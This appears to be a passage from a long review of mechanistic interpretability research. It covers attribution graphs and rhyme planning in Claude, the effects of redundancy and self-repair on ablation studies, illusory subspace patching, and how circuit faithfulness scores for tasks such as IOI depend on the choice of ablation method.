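The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Two models can give the same output on a prompt and compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in the original model. A more serious weakness is that the method holds attention fixed, so the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. The Pythia experiments suggest that where to attend is often what a model learns when an ability appears.

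In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, using 30 million features. In one case, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model considered possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than only when it reached the end, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

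Lindsey and colleagues checked this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Steering the features at other positions had no effect on the last word. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time, usually writing a new line that led up to it. So the planned word seems to be a real intermediate variable, and knowing it helps a person predict a good deal about the line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features didn't capture the plan.

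The graph for 36 + 59 contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was also active outside bare sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in a journal citation where the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. When researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This looks like a small instance of generalisation, the fifth condition for emergence, and the researchers found it from the bottom up.

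These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured a small fraction of the mechanism. They conclude that a faithful description apparently needs "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Krakauer and colleagues cite that remark as a sign that language models lack the economy they associate with intelligence. The remark is also close to what one would expect from the argument in AI Frontiers.

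Lindsey and colleagues still defend working from the bottom up. Once someone has guessed that a model plans its rhymes, simpler tools can test the guess, but the researchers expect guessing to become the harder step as models grow more capable. They themselves had expected the model to improvise. They also regard top-down methods as complementary, so their position is fairly close to that of Holtzman and colleagues. The two groups disagree mostly about which level researchers should begin with.

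### Work since 2025

Later researchers have extended the method and automated some of it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model that takes images as well as text, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *ADAG* (2026) introduces a program that groups the nodes and describes each group in words. Anthropic's researchers had done this by hand after finding no automatic method good enough. Graph size is still a practical problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

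Rhyme planning varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature also tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a plan would be useful, but not after the second. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the same rhymes, but it isn't active at line breaks. An explanation of how one of these models rhymes may therefore not apply to the other, even though they are about the same size.

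Size does seem to matter within a model family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports an experiment with probes trained on 1,000 couplets. If a model plans at the line break, probes there should do better than probes at the first word of the next line. In Gemma-3, the largest advantage at any layer grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear advantage. These probe results are weaker evidence than the steering experiments in Claude. Still, a high-level variable became easier to find in larger models, whereas AI Frontiers expects models to become less transparent as they become more complex. The full graph around that variable may well have grown too.

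## What replacing one component can and cannot show

The claims about the IOI circuit, the arithmetic rules and the rhyme plans in Claude all depend on the same kind of inference. Researchers change part of a model, see the output change, and conclude that the part does a particular job when the model runs normally. This inference can fail because removing a part that normally contributes a lot to the output may have almost no effect, and because a part can have a large effect without carrying the information researchers think it carries.

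### When two parts can do the same job

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the missed effects to the theory of causation behind most circuit experiments. On this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis developed, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In a well-known problem case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so this test implies that neither rock mattered.

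Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 1 to a later component whose output can't exceed 1. Ablating either neuron leaves the output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time will leave both out of the circuit. Testing combinations would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

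The Backup Name Movers are easier to find than two causes that act at once, because removing either of two such causes alone has no effect and researchers don't know where to start. Mueller compares the backups to Billy's rock when Suzy's reaches the bottle first and breaks it. If someone removes Suzy's rock, Billy's breaks the bottle instead. Wang and colleagues found the backups in the same way, by ablating heads they already knew about.

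Mueller suggests also running the test in reverse, by activating a component on prompts where it is normally inactive. In the invented example, switching on either neuron while both are off raises the output from 0 to 1, so this test finds them both. He says nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Effects in these models usually add up, so each part makes some measurable difference. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a finding that a part does nothing, but it doesn't show that published circuits are missing many parts.

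A component can also affect a later component without noticeably affecting the output. Mueller's example is a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which an earlier study had found in a very small Pythia model. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature, and found features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers, or increasing sequences. The original search had left these out because it kept only features that noticeably affected the output.

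### How models compensate for damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) measured how a 7-billion-parameter language model responds when it loses a whole attention layer. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output and let all later layers recompute.

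For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lose whatever they would have taken from the missing layer. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the preferred token lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

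Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can compensate for the damage. They also warn that models may compensate best for the loss of important components, in which case ablation would underrate those components. The compensation is incomplete, though, so ablation still gives some indication of importance.

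Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

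Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from a backup. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. They saw it most clearly in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where no later head or MLP block could have taken over.

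Layers also counteract one another in an undamaged model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. The contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 on a scale where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

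This can make a model seem to repair itself when it has only stopped correcting an earlier layer. Suppose one layer adds 10 to a score and the next subtracts 2 in response. If researchers remove the first layer's contribution, the correction disappears too, and the score falls by 8. The total effect of 8 is smaller than the direct effect of 10, but 8 is the layer's net contribution to the intact model. The finding doesn't explain the Backup Name Movers, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern.

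In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show how much a head's apparent importance in the IOI circuit depends on the direction of patching. They tested every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Copying the clean output of head 9.9, a Name Mover, into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Copying its corrupted output into the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, ranking it twelfth. The gap between the two figures measures interaction, meaning how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

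The heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Corrupting their output in the clean run clearly hurt performance, but restoring it in the corrupted run had almost no effect, because the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to use. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore underestimate either the strongest Name Mover or the heads that guide it.

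Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the Backup Name Movers are a mixed group. Head 10.2 behaves like a backup: its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they ablated the Name Movers. But of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were ablated. The original study used a different form of ablation and selected these heads by their direct effects, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Head 11.2 hurts performance in the intact model but helps when the Name Movers are ablated, so anyone who studied it only in the ablated model would wrongly conclude that it normally helps.

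### A large effect from a nearly constant signal

Redundancy mostly makes useful parts look unimportant. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes the opposite case, where neurons have a large effect but seem to carry no information specific to the question. The paper starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference.

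Yavuz ran a similar experiment on different neurons in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, mainly by how much damage setting them to zero caused, and measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong letters. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

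The neurons passed other common checks. Their separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. The effects were nearly the same when Yavuz reworded the questions, and neurons chosen on the original questions cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. Most researchers would probably take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1 per cent at most. If the neurons had carried information about France, values from a question about another country should have reduced the margin. The activations, typically about 2.5 in size, varied by only about 0.12 between questions.

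An invented formula shows how such a signal can matter so much. Suppose that

margin = (7.3 + n) × s

where n is the neurons' combined signal, which stays close to 2.7, and s is how strongly the rest of the model favours the right letter. The margin is normally 10 × s. Setting n to zero leaves 7.3 × s, a fall of 27 per cent. Using a value of 2.8 from another question gives 10.1 × s, a rise of 1 per cent. Everything that distinguishes one question from another is in s. The real neurons may well work in a similar way, because the strongest one kept its place when Yavuz swapped the two options, so it can't simply be favouring one letter.

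The usual checks don't detect a constant signal, and some favour it. Replacing random neurons tests whether any damage of this size would lower the margin. Here it wouldn't, so a constant signal passes that check. A signal that is the same for every question will also have the same effect on reworded and new questions, so it should transfer well. A radio's power supply would pass a test like this because cutting it silences every station, even though it has no effect on which station is playing.

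The result is a problem for studies that rely on zero ablation. It is much less of a problem for the IOI circuit, which was tested with mean ablation, because mean ablation leaves a constant signal in place. Whether the 12 neurons belong to the mechanism depends on what the researcher wants to explain. They may help explain how the model answers two-option questions at all, but apparently not how it selects the correct answer, Paris.

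This result comes from one small model and one question format. In a second experiment, on questions that require two facts, substituting values from other questions did considerable damage, so groups chosen in this way aren't always generic. Some of those groups also contained separate subsets that could each change the answer.

### Directions that the model does not normally use

Researchers often patch only part of a component's activation. The activation is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and a single concept may correspond to a direction in that space. To patch a direction, researchers change the activation only along that direction, by the amount the two prompts differ on it. They often find the direction with distributed alignment search, which trains the direction so that patching along it gives the answer their hypothesis predicts.

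*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can succeed even when the model doesn't use the direction. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and is (1, 0) on prompt P and (−1, 0) on prompt Q. The first number differs between the prompts, but later parts of the model use only the second, which is 0 on both.

1. Copying the whole activation from P into the run on Q gives (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the output doesn't change.
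2. Now patch only along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together. The prompts differ by 2 in the first number, and the part of that difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1).
3. Adding this to Q's activation gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, and the output changes.

The diagonal combines a number that varies but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the diagonal changes the output through what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, which the model never uses on its own.

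They found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the IOI task. Patching it made the layer appear to carry the position of the names. They expect the same problem in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The layer may instead carry the information twice, in two parts that normally cancel out, but they find it implausible that this would happen in so many layers. They don't reject the method altogether, because in the residual stream they found a direction for the same position information that held up under further tests of how the model uses it.

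In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. A researcher who applied it strictly would therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

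A more recent study, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), gives each side some support. Tanyel and Ayvaz observe that patching along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation does. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, the whole has an effect of 0 and the diagonal an effect of 1, so the perpendicular diagonal must have an effect of −1. Patching along it gives (0, −1), which confirms this.

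Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the last state before the output. Copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole review. A direction trained in the usual way moved the answer about three times as far. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained the direction to match the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same in other models.

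This supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion that training is largely the cause. It also supports Makelov and colleagues' warning, because a large effect from a learned direction is not evidence that the direction isolates a concept well. Researchers can guard against the problem with fairly little extra work by also patching the whole activation and being suspicious of any direction that has a larger effect. The original IOI circuit is less exposed to this problem because it involved no trained directions.

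### Changing two parts together

Even with whole heads and no backups, patching one place at a time can leave two different accounts of a mechanism equally well supported. Kadu and colleagues explain why, and a small invented case shows the idea. Component A has output a and feeds component B, whose output is b = 2a. On the clean prompt both are 0. Two researchers disagree about how the model's output y depends on them:

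First account: y = a + b

Second account: y = a + b + a(b − 2a)

| Intervention | a | b | y, first account | y, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

More single patches wouldn't distinguish the accounts. When the researchers patch A, B recomputes to 2a, so the bracket in the extra term is zero. When they patch B, a stays at 0, which also removes the term. The accounts' predictions differ only when the researchers set both components at once.

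The problem grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues consider all formulas with powers and products up to the third degree. With two components, such a formula has ten coefficients, and if the connection is a straight line, as it is here, single patches can determine only seven combinations of them. That leaves 30 per cent undetermined, rising to 71.4 per cent with five components.

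Real connections aren't exact straight lines, and the problem is milder in trained models. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of formulas in this class, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the kind of interaction in the second account was more than ten times larger when the researchers patched both places together than when they used single patches.

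This matters for circuits because researchers reuse their measurements. If patching a Name Mover changes the logit difference by 0.5, they would like to assume that it still does so after an earlier head has changed. Kadu and colleagues tested that assumption directly on the IOI circuit, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. They compared four outputs:

T = y(both replaced) − y(only A replaced) − y(only B replaced) + y(neither replaced)

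When only A is replaced, B has to stay at its clean output, which an ordinary patch of A doesn't ensure. T is zero if replacing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the invented case, replacing both outputs with 1 gives T = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 under the first account. The same replacement gives T = 1 − (−1) − 1 + 0 = 1 under the second account, because B's effect is 1 when A is clean and 2 when A has changed.

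The researchers combined four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations gave usable results. In the median case, changing the upstream head changed the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. This figure is a root mean square over 256 pairs of replacement values; the largest change within each case had a median of 17.4 per cent. A replication on 24 new prompts, with the analysis fixed in advance, met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates.

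This result favours the published circuit. For these heads, researchers can reuse the single-patch measurement with little error. They could not have learned this by fitting a formula to the single patches. When Kadu and colleagues tried that, the formula's predictions of T were off by a median of 7.45 logits, whereas guessing zero was off by 0.010.

Kadu and colleagues nonetheless call the finding exploratory. They chose the original analysis after seeing the data, and set the replication's thresholds after the first round. They had also planned to compare these pairs with pairs whose upstream heads have no known role in the task, but most of the values for those pairs were too close to numerical noise for a fair comparison, and the plan required every part of the test to succeed. The experiment also holds the Name Mover's output fixed, so it can't test the main claim about the circuit's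 S-Inhibition heads, that they change where the Name Movers attend and therefore what they write.

The small changes are compatible with the large interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for head 9.9, one of the three Name Movers in this test. Kadu and colleagues changed one upstream head at a time, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared head 9.9's effect in two runs where everything else in the model also differed, including the other Name Movers and the heads that can compensate for them. A Name Mover's effect can be almost independent of any single S-Inhibition head and still depend heavily on the rest of the model.

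## Whether faithfulness scores favour the right circuit

Kadu and colleagues changed at most two heads at a time, but scoring a whole circuit takes a much larger intervention. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87 per cent by ablating all but 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at once, and letting those 26 run only at the positions where the circuit uses them. Researchers rely on such scores to judge circuits, and search programs use them to select which edges to keep. If a worse account of the model can get a better score, researchers will misjudge circuits and search programs will keep the wrong edges.

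### How the form of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that each had used a different ablation procedure. They then held the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) fixed and varied the procedure:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, but ablating heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including connections that aren't in the circuit.
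- Using values from single prompts (resampling) instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Averaging over more reference prompts raised it.
- Prompts that name the repeated person first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") scored higher than prompts that name that person second.

Ablating edges at the circuit's own token positions comes closest to testing what Wang and colleagues proposed. With that method, the median faithfulness score was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did.

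The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging or the division comes first. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 per cent and 200 per cent, with an average of 137.5 per cent. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. The example also shows that a circuit can score 100 per cent on average without matching the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found that, with the procedure fixed, scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts could span 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

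Miller and colleagues think the ablation helps to define the task, and they don't conclude that one procedure is correct. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the signal, but not under resampling, which replaces the signal with an identical one from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer while searching with resampling, so their search programs appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used edge resampling both to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three programs recovered it perfectly.

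The same choice arises for IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If the researcher only wants to know how the model picks between the two names, mean ablation is the better choice.

This argument explains only some of the variation. Researchers can use zero and mean ablation to ask different questions, but the number of reference prompts and the order of averaging don't correspond to any difference in what they want to know. The argument also gives little help in choosing between averages and single prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends averages by arguing that they lead to much more complete circuits than patching does. It also concedes that its circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in any activation the researcher's hypothesis treats as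 equivalent.

Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for the docstring task, in which a model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and evaluates them with resampled values. Under mean ablation, accuracy was zero for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. The sensitivity seems to grow with the share of edges ablated, which is a problem because researchers prefer small circuits, and these leave more edges to ablate.

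### Testing circuits against an ideal

There is no built-in standard for judging whether a score of 87 per cent is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set one by working out which properties an ideal circuit would have and testing whether the data contradict the hypothesis that a given circuit has them.

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the better score.
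- **Independence:** once the researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining parts' scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, where the true circuit is known. The induction and docstring circuits came from very small trained transformers, and the IOI and year-range circuits from GPT-2 small.

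| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Docstring | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Year range | Fails | Fails | Fails |

So none of the circuits from trained models is ideal, and the two from the largest model do worst. Some of these failures are less serious than they look, because the equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored very slightly lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above the model on some prompts and far below it on others could pass. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

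The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the year-range circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without making either less faithful. The IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, but that test covered heads, not edges.

On a more forgiving test, the IOI and year-range circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, which are much harder to beat than random circuits the same size as the two being tested. Their scores therefore aren't luck, though the circuits may be flawed in other ways.

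Shi and colleagues also found, puzzlingly, that ablating only the IOI or year-range circuit with resampled values did more damage than ablating the whole model that way. Zero ablation did not produce this result. A plausible reason is that resampling every part gives the model's normal output for the other prompt, whereas resampling only some parts mixes signals from two prompts in a way that never happens when the model runs normally. The damage then comes from this mixture as well as from the loss of the circuit.

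### What happens to the parts that stay

The same mixing occurs when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit to measure its faithfulness. The circuit's components keep their weights, but some of their inputs change.

Suppose a kept component adds up its inputs, then outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 5. On one prompt, it receives 4 from other kept components and 3 from omitted ones, so it outputs 2.

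| What replaces the omitted input of 3 | Total input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 7 | 2 |
| An average of 2 | 6 | 1 |
| A value of 1 from another prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Zero | 4 | 0 |

The component belongs to the mechanism, but it contributes nothing under two of the three ablations. Another component that matters less in the intact model but is less sensitive to its surroundings could look like the better one to keep. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this change in the inputs "context distortion".

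*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range a network normally produces. This is sometimes harmless, but the paper's synthetic examples show that it can also activate a dormant pathway, like those Makelov and colleagues described, with no sign of this in the result.

### Pairs of circuits that the score puts in the wrong order

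To test whether distortion leads researchers to choose worse circuits, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size for the same task. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by its KL divergence from the full model, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's and is 0 when they match. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, mistakes included. For the year-range task, they counted any completion with a later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence does worse on the second measure.

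The circuits came from four search methods: ACDC; edge attribution patching (EAP); EAP-IG, which refines EAP by averaging gradients over several intermediate inputs; and Edge-SP, which learns by optimisation which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times on each of four tasks, including IOI, and compared circuits from the same method. The table gives the share of pairs misranked under each form of ablation. The last column shows how many percentage points of agreement a researcher would lose, on average, by following a wrong ranking under resampling.

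| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 |

Ranking at random would get about half the pairs wrong, ignoring ties, so the score is informative under resampling and much less so under zero ablation. Other metrics did only slightly better than KL divergence. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of pairs across the four methods, compared with 17.6 per cent for a probability-based measure and 16.4 per cent for the logit difference.

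The losses under resampling are small, though. One point is a single prompt in the test set of 100, so a different set of prompts might well have reversed some of these pairs. The losses were larger when Geng and colleagues made their own circuits by replacing parts of published ones with other parts of the model. With zero ablation on the year-range task, the score misranked 53.4 per cent of these new pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher agreed with the yardstick 25.5 points less often on average.

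That yardstick depends on resampling, because Geng and colleagues ran the circuits with resampled values when they checked the circuits' answers. The "better" circuit in a pair is therefore the one that does better when the missing signals come from other prompts. The higher rates of misranking under mean and zero ablation partly reflect these methods' disagreement with resampling. Someone who considered mean ablation the right test could use it as the yardstick instead, and resampling might then look unreliable.

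In the resampling column, the score and the yardstick use the same kind of replacement, so the reversals there must come from the change of prompts or from the difference between comparing probabilities and comparing answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.90 and 0.10. The first circuit has a much better KL score (0.007 against 0.41, where lower is better), but the second ranks higher on the yardstick because it also answers "Mary". The KL score isn't obviously wrong here, since the first circuit comes close to reproducing the model's nearly even split between the two names.

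The score can distinguish a published circuit from an altered version of it. The published IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99 per cent of the test prompts, and replacing a fifth of its edges lowered this to 66 per cent on average. But the published docstring circuit agreed on only 34 per cent, and the circuits from three of the four search methods did slightly better on average. When agreement is that low, a lead of a few points is weak evidence of which circuit is closer to the mechanism. Geng and colleagues say that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, and that a circuit can match a model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

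In a further experiment, they found evidence that context distortion contributes to misranking. They took 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half from the language-model tasks and half from small models with known mechanisms. Each pair was ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, and the error lowered agreement by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the omitted connections and checked whether the other circuit now scored higher. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair and counted a selection only if it worked on both sets of prompts. This reversed 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough, and these were typically the omitted inputs to a single component.

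This is good evidence that the score can depend on a few inputs from outside the circuit. It is less clear that these inputs explain most misrankings, because fifty attempts give the search many chances to succeed. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Restoring signals is not a better way to score circuits either, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed alone.

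### Solving the task and explaining the model

Average scores also hide failures on particular prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases by pairing each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measuring the circuit's KL divergence from the model on all million pairs. The average was 5.2 and the worst was 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, and they suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences. The year-range circuit did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

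*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* examines a more systematic failure by separating the prompts a model gets right from those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. These are the results for four IOI circuits under mean ablation:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
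| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names are possible answers, so when the model is wrong and the published circuit gives the other name, the circuit is correct. The circuit is a better account of how to solve the task than the model is, but it doesn't fully explain the model because it leaves out whatever caused the mistakes.

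This barely affects average scores. The model is right on 99.1 per cent of prompts, so a procedure that always gave the correct name would agree with it 99.1 per cent of the time, without showing how the model finds the name. The faithfulness formula adds to the problem, because a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes has a higher average logit difference. Edge Pruning, which has the highest faithfulness in the table, reproduces the fewest mistakes.

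*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark called MIB, which tries to separate the two aims with two scores. The first rewards a circuit for including parts that help with the task. The second measures how far the circuit's preference for the correct answer is from the model's, so it also penalises a circuit that prefers the correct answer more strongly than the model does. The second score is better for explaining a model's behaviour, including behaviour nobody wants. But it compares averages, so too strong a preference on some prompts can cancel out too weak a preference on others.

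Mistakes might be harder to reproduce simply because they tend to be close calls. When the model's top two answers have nearly equal logits, a small disturbance can change its choice. The researchers therefore matched each mistake with a correct answer that the model gave by a similar margin. On multiple-choice science questions, this removed some of the gaps. A circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that kept 2 per cent of the edges agreed with 80.0 per cent of the model's correct answers overall but only 46.7 per cent of the matched ones, fewer than the 54.9 per cent of mistakes it agreed with. All the IOI gaps remained. The published circuit still agreed with 94.9 per cent of matched correct answers and 14.8 per cent of mistakes, so close calls explain very little of its failure.

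The form of ablation matters here too. With resampling, the published IOI circuit reproduced 40.6 per cent of the mistakes, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91 per cent. Similarly, giving mistakes half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on mistakes from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

Putting back omitted heads worked much better. Starting from the published circuit, the researchers searched for heads to add at particular positions, such as the final word or the first name, and settled on 63 additions. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on the model's mistakes and fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent on its correct answers. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement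 on mistakes to a median of 29.3 per cent and a maximum of 41.3, and shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4 per cent. The larger circuit matched the model on 137 more mistakes but 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, so overall agreement would have hidden nearly all of the improvement.

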